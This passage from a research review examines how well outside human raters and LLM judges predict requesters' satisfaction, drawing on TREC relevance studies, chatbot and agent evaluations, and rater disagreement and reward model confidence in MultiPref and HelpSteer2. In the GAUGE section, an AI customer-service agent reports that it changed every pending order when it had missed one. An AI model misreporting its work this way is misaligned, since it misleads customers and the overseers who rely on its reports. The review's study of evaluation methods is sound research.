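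The system rankings were again fairly stable, with average tau values of 0.879 and 0.897 under two ways of combining the judgements. About 94–95% of pairs of systems therefore stayed in the same order. The systems whose ranks changed most used large language models or were trained on their outputs.

Parry and colleagues also treated their annotators' combined grades as if a search engine had produced them and scored the resulting ranking against the original judgements. It scored 0.81 out of 1, about the same as the best search systems. A system that scores much higher may have learned how the original assessors interpreted the queries, without being more useful to searchers.

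Rankings can survive this much disagreement because they average over many requests. Suppose system A is better than system B by d points on average, and an outside rater compares them on each of n requests. The lead that the raters report is roughly:

reported lead = d + b + noise

Here b is a bias that the raters share, such as a liking for B's style. The noise covers misjudgements that differ from request to request, including wrong guesses about the intent that favour A on one request and B on the next. Its typical size is s/√n, where s is the spread of the individual ratings, so it shrinks as the number of requests grows. The shared bias does not. If s is 1, the chance that the raters correctly put A first is:

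| True lead (d) | Shared bias (b) | With 50 requests | With 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 64% | Almost 100% |
| 0.05 | −0.08 | 42% | 2% |

With 50 requests, random misjudgements often hide a small lead but rarely a large one, and adding requests solves the problem. If raters share a bias larger than the true lead, however, more requests only increase confidence in the wrong answer. This may have happened with the Google change that outside raters disliked in repeated tests.

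Shared bias is probably a greater danger when rating language models than when rating the search systems in TREC. All the search systems retrieved documents from the same collection, so a rater's taste for tidy documents would distort the ranking only if some systems retrieved more of them. A language model writes its own responses, often in a recognisable style. If raters like that style for reasons unrelated to what requesters need, they would favour that model across many requests.

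The direction of the mistakes matters too. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* describes simulations in which rankings stayed stable when assessors marked too few documents relevant, but were disrupted when assessors marked too many. In the film-recommendation experiments of Siro and colleagues, raters with less context accepted more responses as relevant, which is the kind of mistake that disrupted rankings in the simulations.

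### Can outside raters tell whether a user was satisfied?

Chatbot developers often need to know whether a particular conversation went well, so rating errors can matter even if they cancel out across a ranking. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) studied individual conversations. Over 45 days, 51 users brought questions they really had to 25 people who acted as an AI search assistant and looked up the answers online. The users rated each reply and the whole conversation from 0 to 4, across 1,131 conversations in Chinese.

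Nine outside raters, in groups of three, then read conversations and rated them from the user's point of view. The researchers compared the median of the three ratings with the user's own.

| Measure | Whole conversation | Single reply |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating as the user | 33% | 39% |
| Same rating after merging "satisfied" and "highly satisfied" | 62% | 68% |
| Same order as the user for two items that the user rated differently | 71% | 74% |

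People use rating scales differently, which explains some of the low agreement in the first row. The last row compares two ratings from the same user, which avoids this problem, but the outside raters still failed to match the user's order more than a quarter of the time.

The outside raters initially disagreed with each other as well. Chu and colleagues had them reconsider their ratings, look at the others' ratings and then discuss their differences. Their agreement on whole conversations rose from a kappa of −0.13 to an almost perfect 0.96, but they didn't get much better at judging the user's satisfaction and still gave the user's exact rating less than 40% of the time.

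Taking a majority vote also discarded useful information. When two raters agreed on a conversation's rating and the third dissented, the user agreed with the majority 48% of the time and with the dissenter 37%. Unanimous verdicts were more reliable, and the user agreed with 91% of those on whole conversations after the researchers merged the top two ratings.

In 33 conversations, the user and the outside raters differed by at least two points. The user gave the lower rating in 29 of them, which suggests that outside raters often miss reasons for dissatisfaction. Eight of these users complained that replies were too short to contain enough useful information, and three that replies were too long. Two complained that the assistant was slow, which may be hard to notice when reading a finished conversation.

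These complaints were more often about short replies that outside raters accepted but the user found inadequate, which doesn't fit the idea that outside raters simply reward length. A rater who doesn't know how much detail the user needs can err in both directions, as the averaging account predicts, but 33 conversations are too few to establish a pattern.

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, found the same contrast between single conversations and whole systems. They used 1,920 conversations in which people talked to one of four chatbots about an emotional situation and then gave a rating. Three outside raters judged each conversation, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.32 with the participants' ratings.

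When the researchers averaged the ratings for each system, the correlation rose to 0.97, but this figure depends on the size of the differences between systems, and one chatbot stood far apart from the rest. The correlation between the rank orders was 0.61, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Outside raters could identify the chatbot that stood out but could not reliably separate the others. They also missed that participants had rated the chatbots differently in happy and unhappy situations.

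The participants were acting out situations the researchers had assigned, so they had no needs that the outside raters couldn't see. Their ratings may have differed because taking part in a conversation feels different from reading it. This may also explain some of the gap between requesters and outside raters in other studies. If so, telling raters the requester's goal would not remove that part of the gap.

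Using more outside raters can make their average steadier. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers rate 200 film-recommendation conversations on 18 qualities. For satisfaction, reliability (the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between conversations) was 0.30 with one rater and 0.69 with the average of about five. The study had no ratings from the people who had asked for the recommendations, so even a reliable average might have been wrong about their satisfaction.

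The crowdworkers' ratings of many qualities were also correlated. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system again were almost interchangeable, and ratings of accuracy and usefulness were closely correlated with each other. Müller and colleagues conclude that the raters formed one general impression and applied it to most of the questions. If that impression depends partly on polish, polish may still affect ratings of usefulness even when raters are asked about usefulness separately.

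### Does the gap remain with newer language models?

Few researchers have had requesters and outside raters judge the same responses from recent language models. The closest study is *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), which collected 314 conversations between crowdworkers and either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. The crowdworkers described a personal emotional experience in half of the conversations and explored a topic the researchers assigned in the other half. The crowdworkers rated how much they liked each conversation, and three outside raters later judged 96 of the conversations as if they had been the user.

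| Correlation between users' and outside raters' scores | Personal experiences | Assigned topics |
|---|---|---|
| How much the user liked the conversation | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| How similar the chatbot's style was to the user's | −0.28 | 0.01 |

Outside raters were poor at judging which conversations users had liked. In one, a user talked about moving out west and gave the conversation 1 out of 5, while the outside raters' average was 3.67. The correlation between users' and outside raters' scores was lower for conversations about personal experiences, where users knew more that the raters didn't, but with about 50 conversations of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

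Users tended to like a conversation more when they felt that the chatbot's writing style was similar to their own, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.67. Outside raters' judgements of the same similarity barely predicted what users liked, which is surprising because both groups could read the same text. Users who enjoyed a conversation may have exaggerated the similarity afterwards. If they didn't, even tone may affect the person in the conversation differently from someone reading it later, although a rater can judge tone without knowing what the user intended.

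For ordinary requests to a language model, the closest comparison is still in HH-RLHF, where Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with the crowdworkers who had written the messages.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer for users with different profiles. A language model plays each user as the requester, with a full description of what that user needs. Two people and an automated judge also rated the agents' work as outsiders. The people, who each rated 990 results, agreed more with the automated judge (weighted kappa of 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated user. But the simulated user's ratings separated successful results from failures better.

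Agreement between people and an automated judge can therefore be misleading when neither knows everything the requester needs. However, the simulated user could check the results against a complete written description of the need, which real requesters may not have.

Outside raters can struggle even after reading about the user. The six raters in *From Feelings to Metrics* saw a description of the user, and they agreed about the overall winner 94% of the time on the original coding requests. On requests rewritten for a particular user, pairs of raters agreed on separate qualities, such as clarity, only 58% of the time, even with ties excluded. The two percentages measure different things, and the researchers call the second result inconclusive because the sample was small. They suggest that the rewritten requests were harder because raters had to track more requirements and judge for someone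 whose preferences they might not share.

Requesters don't always agree with themselves, which limits how closely anyone else can match them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. If each choice had the same chance of reflecting a settled preference, an outside rater who knew that preference would match about 80% of the requester's choices.

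## Do automated judges do better when they are given the goal?

Automated judges tend to rate more accurately when they know the goal, but they often misuse what they know. Supplying the goal is easy, because an automated judge can read a page of background before every rating. In the experiment with invented goals, context raised agreement more among automated judges than among people. But judges can agree and all be wrong, so a better test compares their ratings with the requester's own verdict, or with a record of whether the requester got what they asked for.

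### How much did a description of the search help GPT-4?

*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind at Microsoft. GPT-4 judged whether documents were relevant to search topics from TREC. The people who wrote the topics, who are the closest thing TREC has to requesters, had already judged the same documents, so the researchers could compare GPT-4's judgments with theirs.

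Each topic has a short query, a description and a longer narrative. For the query "hubble telescope achievements", the description restates the query as a request for what the space telescope has achieved since its launch. The narrative limits this to scientific achievements, so a document that covers only the telescope's faults and repairs is not relevant.

The researchers made 32 prompts by including or leaving out five optional parts, and tested each prompt on 3,000 topic-document pairs.

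| Part added to the prompt | Average change in kappa |
|---|---|
| Scores for topicality and trustworthiness before the overall score | +0.21 |
| Narrative | +0.06 |
| Description | +0.01 |
| A statement that the judge is a search quality rater | −0.04 |
| An instruction to simulate five raters | −0.13 |

Asking GPT-4 for separate scores helped more than three times as much as including the narrative. Thomas and colleagues think the benefit probably came from working in steps, not from the particular two aspects they chose. If so, GPT-4 improved more by using the information it had better than by getting extra information about the goal.

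The narrative mainly helped prompts that were otherwise poor. It raised kappa by about 0.08 on average when the prompt also told GPT-4 to simulate five raters, but by only 0.03 when it didn't. Adding both the description and the narrative to the plainest prompt barely changed kappa, from 0.38 to 0.37. Adding both to the prompt that asked for separate scores raised kappa from 0.60 to 0.64, the highest of all 32 prompts.

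The gain may be small partly because GPT-4 already knew enough about these public topics to guess what the searcher meant. The Hubble query is also much more specific than "Is coffee good for you?", so these results may understate how much knowing the goal helps when a request is vague.

The wording of the instructions mattered more than whether the judge was given the goal. When the researchers paraphrased the best prompt in 42 ways, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. In one case, shorter and plainer instructions raised kappa from 0.64 to 0.72. The researchers saw no obvious reason why some versions did better than others.

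They also tested GPT-4 on real Bing searches. Employees, contractors and members of the public had marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time they searched. Their ratings produced about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, while Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate and the best crowd workers were 19% more accurate. GPT-4 also cost about a twentieth as much as typical crowd workers.

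This shows that an automated judge can predict a requester's preferences better than outside human raters, but it doesn't show how much of GPT-4's lead came from knowing the goal. The Bing data included descriptions of what each searcher needed, and Thomas and colleagues warn that their labels would be less accurate for ordinary queries that lack these descriptions. They also chose the prompt that had performed best in private experiments, which may have given GPT-4 a further advantage.

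A later study of search results, *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026), compared four language models as judges. The models agreed with each other more and marked fewer documents as relevant when they saw a fuller statement of the need than when they saw only the query, though they still accepted more documents than people did. Similarly, Siro and colleagues found that people accepted more film recommendations when they knew less about the requester.

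### Can an informed judge tell success from failure?

When an AI agent handles a customer's order, a program can check whether the order changed as the customer asked. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used such checks to test automated judges at Amazon. A language model simulated customers with retail or airline problems, and 25 versions of AI agents from six providers tried to help them. The agents did not complete the task in 40.2% of the roughly 3,700 conversations.

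Two kinds of automated judge scored the conversations from 1 to 7. Both were given the dialogue between the customer and the agent. One was also given the goal and the agent's tool calls, which are its commands to the company's systems.

| | Informed judge | Uninformed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Full transcript, including the goal and tool calls | The visible conversation only |
| Role | A supervisor deciding whether the agent is safe to release | An ordinary shopper who has just finished the chat |
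| Main question | Did the agent follow policy and complete the task? | How did the conversation feel? |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Failures among conversations scored 5 or higher | 20.0% | 32.7% |

AUC measures how well a judge's scores separate successful conversations from failed ones. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen successful conversation higher than a randomly chosen failed one, counting a tie as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and a judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. The informed judge therefore scored the successful conversation higher about 73% of the time, while the uninformed judge did no better than guessing.

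The failure rate was 32.7% among conversations that the uninformed judge scored at least 5, compared with 40.2% overall, so its high scores may still have carried a little information. This difference may not show up in the AUC, which covers the whole scale.

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on what evidence it can see, not on how capable it is. However, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evidence, because the two judges also had different roles and answered different questions. The informed judge also saw both the goal and the tool calls, while the uninformed judge saw neither. A judge given only the goal might have done almost as well as the informed judge, or hardly better than the uninformed one.

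An example from a second dataset, of mathematics tutoring, suggests that what a judge is asked to rate matters a lot. In the problem, 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, but gave the total as 165 instead of 330. A human rater gave the conversation 10 out of 10, and the judge that rated feelings gave it 7 out of 7. The judge that rated whether the task was completed gave it 1 out of 7. The judge that rated feelings did not need hidden information to catch the mistake, since anyone could have found it by multiplying 30 by 11.

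A judge that knew the goal could still miss a failure. In one retail conversation, a customer asked the agent to change all their pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, v-neck, polyester shirt. The agent said it had made the changes and the customer left satisfied, but the agent had missed an order. Both judges gave the conversation 7 out of 7.

The informed judge did better at ranking whole agents. Its average scores put the 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, the informed judge preferred the worse agent in 31% of pairs, and the uninformed judge did so in 30%. Seeing the goal and tool calls helped the judge identify failed conversations, but gave it no clear advantage in choosing between agents of similar quality.

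### What did the human panel see?

Bodhwani and colleagues also had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations. The panel rated 40 of them satisfying (at least 5 out of 7), but the agent had failed the task in 23 of those (57.5%). The failure rate across all 150 was 57.3%, so the agent was no more likely to have succeeded when the panel was satisfied. The panel's AUC was 0.44, slightly worse than chance.

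The instructions told the panel to rate the feeling of being served, not the mechanics, and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. The panel saw only the visible conversation and wasn't asked to judge success, so their ratings don't show that people need to know the goal to judge it.

The panel's ratings of perceived helpfulness come closer to a judgement of success, and 63.3% of the conversations with high helpfulness ratings had failed. But the panel was told to rate feelings here too, and its ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, clarity and respect rose and fell together. Bodhwani and colleagues think all four mostly reflected whether the interaction felt good.

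The 57.5% figure is also imprecise. With only 40 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 71%. It can't be compared with the informed judge's 20.0% either, because the panel rated a different set of conversations, in which some agents had deliberately tight limits on how long they could write or work. One version never completed a task because the limit cut its conversations off too early. The panel still gave that version an average of 4.6 out of 7, the highest score of the four most restricted versions.

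The informed judge accepted 63 of what appear to be the same 150 conversations, and 47.6% of those 63 had failed. That is about 10 points below the overall failure rate, a much smaller improvement than on the main set. The small sample makes this figure uncertain too, but it suggests that the judge's reliability depends on which agents it is rating.

### Does a user's background tell a judge what they will like?

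A program can check whether an order changed, but the usefulness of a research report depends on the reader. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* with MyScholarQA, a tool that writes reports on scientific literature for a particular researcher. The tool infers a profile of the researcher from papers they choose, suggests ways to tailor the report, and carries out the suggestions they accept.

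The tool did well in tests with simulated users and an automated judge. Then 21 computer scientists tried it in 90-minute interviews, each bringing five papers and three questions of their own. They were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, but their complaints fell into nine common types that the earlier tests had not revealed. For example, some profiles overstated a user's expertise, some suggestions were too narrow, and some reports were too vague.

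The researchers then checked whether automated judges could have predicted these complaints. For each type, they took outputs a user had disliked and matched each one with two outputs the same user had liked. They chose one of the two for its similar style, so that judges couldn't succeed just by recognising a style the user liked. Four judges received the papers and other material the user had seen, a definition of the possible problem and six worked examples.

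Since users liked two outputs in three, a judge that always predicted "liked" would be right 67% of the time. None of the four judges did significantly better. Giving them fewer examples, or simply asking whether the user would be satisfied, didn't help.

This is a demanding standard. Suppose a judge recognised 60% of the disliked outputs and 65% of the liked ones. It would be right only 63% of the time, which is below the baseline, but it would still provide some useful warnings, whereas always predicting "liked" provides none. The result therefore shows that the judges were poor substitutes for users, though their predictions may still have been useful.

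The judges also didn't fully know what the user wanted. They had the user's papers, but a list of papers doesn't show why someone is asking a question today. Some users rejected statements in their profile that were accurate but unimportant to them, and others rejected suggestions because they didn't trust the tool to carry them out. These reasons may not have been in the material the judges received. Balepur and colleagues gave every judge the user's background and used no outside human raters, so the study can't show whether the background helped or whether other people would have done better.

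Automated judges can look much better when no real user can disagree with them. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, asked automated judges which of two booking conversations a simulated user would find more satisfying. In 175 human-checked pairs, people agreed with the judges 59.0% of the time and with each other only 47.4% of the time. The judges had captured what outside observers tend to think, but because the user was simulated, no requester could say whether the observers were right.

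### Do judges use what they know about the requester correctly?

Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested judges in *PERSEVALBENCH* on cases where the conversation contained the facts they needed. Each of the 403 scenarios has a long conversation, a new request and two possible responses. One response uses the user's earlier statements properly, and the other contains a deliberate mistake. The researchers kept the two similar in style, completeness and factual accuracy so that judges could not pick the better one by its polish.

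In one scenario, a user looking for a gym has said repeatedly that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy and must avoid places with nuts. She later asks whether her daughter could use the gym's nutrition station. The wrong response recommends the station without mentioning the allergy. This resembles the coffee question, except that the judge can read the medical fact in the conversation.

A response that ignores relevant facts is under-personalised. An over-personalised response uses facts that don't apply, such as a user's dislike of tribute bands when recommending a restaurant. Judges saw one response at a time and classified it as right, under-personalised or over-personalised. Two graduate students did the same task for 100 scenarios.

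| Judge | Caught under-personalised responses | Caught over-personalised responses | Wrongly faulted good responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of two) | 94.4% | 56.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |

People were much better at noticing when a response left out something that mattered. Each student caught 34 of the 36 under-personalised responses, while Kimi K2.5 caught 23. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 caught more of the over-personalised responses than the students did, but Kimi K2.5 also wrongly faulted about a quarter of the good responses.

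The researchers also tested a fifth judge, Claude Opus 4.6, but did not publish its separate results, so it may have scored higher than 63.9%, the best published score. Newer judges may also do better. A language model wrote the conversations, and the students were outside raters too, so the benchmark measures whether judges can follow a stated need, not whether they can satisfy a real requester.

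Judges often noticed that something was wrong but misidentified the problem. When the five judges assessed under-personalised responses, they called them over-personalised in 26.6% of verdicts. Liu and colleagues read the explanations for all 173 of these errors. In every case, the judge cited something the user had really said but misjudged whether it applied or how much it should count.

This kind of mistake could be harmful if a developer trained a model on the verdicts. A model that had ignored the peanut allergy would get feedback that it had relied too much on the user's background, and might learn to use even less of it.

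The judges chose the right response 89.0% of the time when they saw both together, compared with 63.0% when they scored each separately. The gap arose mostly because separate scores often tied. Seeing a response that mentions the allergy may make a judge more likely to penalize the other for omitting it. But the researchers had matched the responses for style. In ordinary comparisons, a judge's bias toward lists or long responses could reduce this benefit.

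### Which failures come from missing information?

A judge can misjudge a response because it lacks a fact about the requester, or because it has the fact and fails to use it. Liu and colleagues came close to separating these two causes. In 50 scenarios, they kept the request and responses the same and varied how much of the conversation judges saw.

| What the judges saw | Right about both responses | Wrongly faulted the good response |
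|---|---|---|
| The new request only | 38.8% | 20.8% |
| The conversation without the relevant messages | 19.6% | 67.6% |
| The conversation without an equal number of unrelated messages | 60.8% | 14.4% |
| The full conversation | 64.0% | 12.4% |

Missing information caused many of the mistakes. Judges were right about both responses 25 percentage points more often with the full conversation than with the request alone. Removing unrelated messages from the conversation made little difference, so the judges benefited from the relevant facts and not just from a longer text.

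Judges did worse with partial context than with none. Without the relevant messages, they wrongly faulted about two-thirds of the good responses, probably because correct facts about the user looked made up. Shortening a conversation before sending it to a judge could therefore make the ratings less accurate than sending only the last request.

Even with the full conversation, judges misjudged at least one of the two responses in 36% of scenarios. They had the necessary facts, so the problem was mostly failing to use them rather than failing to find them in a long conversation. In the full set of scenarios, highlighting the relevant messages raised the share of mistakes that the four reported judges caught by only 1.5 to 4 points. But some of the 36% may be debatable cases, since the two students disagreed with each other on 16.5% of responses.

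Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found a similar division when 13 judges decided whether requests were safe. One test used 194 requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, which the judges were unlikely to know. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised their average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. (F1 combines the share of unsafe requests that a judge catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.) Irrelevant explanations had no notable effect. In another dataset, explanations of regional terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because most judges already understood the terms.

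The judges were much less likely to change their standards. When Alloula and colleagues gave them a different definition of what counts as unsafe, the judges mostly kept applying the one they had learned in training. If the same is true of helpfulness, a judge told that the requester wants a blunt two-line answer may still rate a thorough one higher.

The results from Thomas and colleagues fit this division too. The narrative filled a small gap in the information GPT-4 had about the search, while asking for separate scores produced a larger gain without adding any information about the searcher. The missed T-shirt order in the Amazon study also looks like a failure to use information, since the judge had both the customer's goal of changing every pending order and a record of what the agent had done.

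The larger results from that study are harder to classify. The gap between AUCs of 0.73 and 0.49 combines the effects of the goal, the tool calls and the question, and the human panel's ratings mainly reflect the instruction to judge feelings. In the MyScholarQA study, some failures probably came from missing information, because the judges had the users' papers but not their reasons for asking. Others may have come from misreading those papers. Telling the two apart would have required giving the judges each user's stated purpose.

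## What does disagreement between raters reveal, and what do reward models make of it?

When several people rate the same pair of responses, a split vote can mean that someone was careless, that the raters have different tastes, or that they imagined different requesters. Developers usually reduce the votes to one majority label before training, which hides the split. Zhang and colleagues worked with the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 teams to publish the individual votes from both datasets. Raters had often disagreed, mostly about length, format and what the request meant. Reward models trained on the votes were about as confident on pairs that divided raters as on pairs they agreed on.

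### How often do raters disagree, and about what?

Zhang and colleagues count a pair as divided when raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair, and 39% of roughly 10,000 pairs were divided. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response separately, so the researchers inferred preferences from the difference between the two scores. By this measure, 24% of roughly 12,000 pairs were divided.

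Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues reported a much higher 0.791 for helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, partly because they left out disputed ratings that the new analysis restored. The 0.389 also appears to measure agreement on the difference between two scores, which combines the errors in both.

To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 pairs from each dataset that had split the raters and drew up a list of categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset.

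| Cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which valid reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | When and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing was better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
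| Errors | How much a mistake in a response mattered, if they noticed it | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The table leaves out disputes about refusals, which were common only in MultiPref.

One pair of responses answered the question "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" The first listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the second said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another pair answered the request "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and asked what to do next.

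The evidence about why raters disagreed is weaker than the evidence about how many pairs divided them. With samples this small, a figure of 20% could be off by about 10 points, and the three researchers agreed only moderately on the labels (kappa of about 0.6). They also examined only divided pairs, so length may not explain the disputes if responses differ in length just as often when raters agree.

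Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than rater error. But the "errors" row covers mistakes in the responses, and a rater's lapse of attention can't be seen in the text. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which people contradicted their own earlier labels about 25% of the time. If raters all had the same view of which response was better, but made enough mistakes to contradict themselves that often, four raters would split on about 47% of pairs. This estimate is rough because it ignores ties, but it shows that a 39% rate of division doesn't rule out noise by itself.

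### Were the raters expressing taste or guessing?

Zhang and colleagues classify verbosity, format and complexity as response style, which they attribute mainly to individual taste. However, the raters were not going to use the responses themselves. For example, one requester had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wasn't sure what it meant. A rater might choose the less technical explanation because they like simple explanations or because they think this requester is a beginner, and the vote would be the same in both cases.

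The researchers labelled the task as underspecified in about a fifth of the disputes, and they attribute more than three-quarters to factors such as complexity, verbosity and differing interpretations of the request. Missing intent could therefore explain anything from about a fifth to more than three-quarters of the disputes.

Even the higher figure would miss some of the effect, because raters who don't know the requester's intent can also agree on the wrong response, and those pairs don't count as divided. But frequent disputes about length and format suggest that raters don't all reward the same kind of polish. Raters may favour longer responses on average even if many of them prefer shorter ones.

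Whether a disagreement between raters comes from taste or guessing affects what developers should do with it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends treating disagreement as noise when an item has one correct label, such as how often a name appears in a document, and keeping it when the label depends on people's beliefs and experiences, as in identifying sexist language.

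Judging a response for a stranger doesn't fit neatly into either category. The requester had a specific need, so one response may have been better, but the raters couldn't tell which. Keeping both sides of the vote might then preserve two guesses about what one person wanted rather than two points of view. The split would still be useful if many people send the same request and raters imagine them in realistic proportions. If 30% of raters imagine a specialist and 30% of requesters are specialists, the votes show how often each response would suit the person asking.

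Existing classifications of rater disagreement only partly capture the problem of missing intent. Xu and Jurgens sort the causes of disagreement into features of the data, the task and the raters. Missing intent belongs to the first two, since they list missing context under data and underspecified instructions under the task. Few of the more than 110 works they review model data or task causes, and most effort has gone into modelling the raters. A model of the raters could learn that one of them likes short answers, but not that a particular requester wanted a short answer.

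The survey describes an earlier scheme by Sandri and colleagues (2023) that does give missing information its own category, alongside sloppiness, ambiguity and subjectivity. They developed it for offensive language, where subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) distinguishes between disagreements caused by ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values in ratings used to train language models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some raters may have no real preference and choose only because the task requires an answer.

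### Can votes alone separate the causes?

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous votes between two options can't identify the cause of a split, however many votes there are. For example, three different situations can all produce a 50–50 vote:

- Every rater's preference changes at random from one moment to the next.
- Half of the raters always choose A, and the other half always choose B.
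- Every rater considers the responses equal but has to pick one.

Letting raters call a tie reveals how common the third situation is. Asking the same raters again helps with the other two, because stable camps repeat their choices and random choosers don't. Saravanan and colleagues show that:

disagreement between raters − disagreement of raters with themselves = τ / 2

Here τ measures stable disagreement, from 0 when all raters have the same tendencies to 1 when they form two equal, opposing groups whose members never change their judgments.

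Suppose 60% of raters assume that a beginner asked about Schrödinger's cat and choose the simple answer 90% of the time. The other 40% assume that a specialist asked and choose the technical answer 90% of the time. Two different raters would disagree about 49% of the time, but one rater judging the pair twice would choose differently only 18% of the time. The gap of 31 points gives a τ of about 0.61, so most of the disagreement comes from stable differences between raters.

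The numbers would be the same if 60% of raters just preferred simple answers. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that stable disagreement can come from differing values or hidden interpretations of the task. They tested their method only on simulated votes, so their results don't show how common each cause is in real ratings.

Telling the raters the intent could help show whether they had been guessing at it or applying their own tastes. If they had been guessing, and were now all told that a beginner was asking, each would choose the simple answer 90% of the time. Disagreement between raters would fall from 49% to 18%, the same as their disagreement with themselves. If they kept applying their own tastes, it would stay at 49%. The closest evidence from people is the small rise in agreement that Malaviya and colleagues found when they added context. Their raters didn't judge the same pair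 twice, so the rise could reflect less guessing or less noise.

A fall in disagreement would not prove that raters had been guessing, either. Some may rely on their own taste until they learn about the requester. Researchers could check by asking uninformed raters to describe the person they imagined, as Parry and colleagues did with search queries. If raters who imagined the same person still disagreed, taste would be a more likely explanation.

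Dsouza and Kovatchev came close to running the repeated test by having students judge the same responses both by scoring them and by choosing between them. The students disagreed with themselves across the two tasks about as often as they disagreed with each other. Taken at face value, this suggests almost no stable disagreement between them. But changing the task probably made the students look less consistent than they were, and the formula doesn't allow for the ties in their data.

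Raters' reading behavior could help identify careless votes. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded mouse movements while people compared responses. It suggests treating repeated rereading as a possible sign of low confidence and unusually fast reading as a possible sign of poor work. These signs don't show which requester a careful, confident rater had in mind.

Instructions can hide disagreement between raters without resolving it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told raters to prefer the shorter answer when two responses were otherwise tied. This rule should raise agreement, but it also turns ties into recorded preferences for brevity, even if the requester wanted detail. Kraus and Kroll describe an extreme case from research on television violence, in which strict definitions produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama.

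### Why are reward models confident about divided pairs?

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B, some on majority labels and others on every individual vote. For each test pair, they recorded the probability the model assigned to the response it scored higher.

| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
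|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Raters divided | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Raters divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about pairs that raters disagreed on than about pairs they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, it was slightly less confident about the disputed pairs, but it still gave the response it ranked higher an average probability of 72.2%. Raters strongly disagreed on 74 of the 500 MultiPref test pairs and 69 of the 576 from HelpSteer2.

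Majority labels cause part of the problem because a four-to-none vote and a three-to-one vote produce the same label. Bradley-Terry training then pushes the two responses' scores apart in the same way in both cases. When the model trains on every vote, the target for a three-to-one split is instead a 75% probability that a rater prefers the majority's choice, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1 points. Training this way made the models less confident about every type of pair, but it hardly helped them distinguish pairs that divided raters from pairs on which raters agreed.

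One likely reason is that reward models have to apply what they learn to new text. If 60% of raters prefer longer answers, a model may learn that length raises the score. It will then predict a clear winner when two responses differ greatly in length, which is when raters are most likely to disagree about length. This would fit the higher confidence on strongly divided pairs, although the study didn't test this.

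A more basic limit is that similar scores can't show whether two responses are interchangeable or suit different people. Two nearly identical answers about antibiotics should get similar scores, because either will do. A simple answer for schoolchildren and a technical one for pharmacists may also get similar scores if the two groups are equally common, but then it would help to know who is asking. A model that averages over hidden groups can also rank responses in the wrong order, as the Borda count theorem shows.

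### Can a reward model recognise a divided pair?

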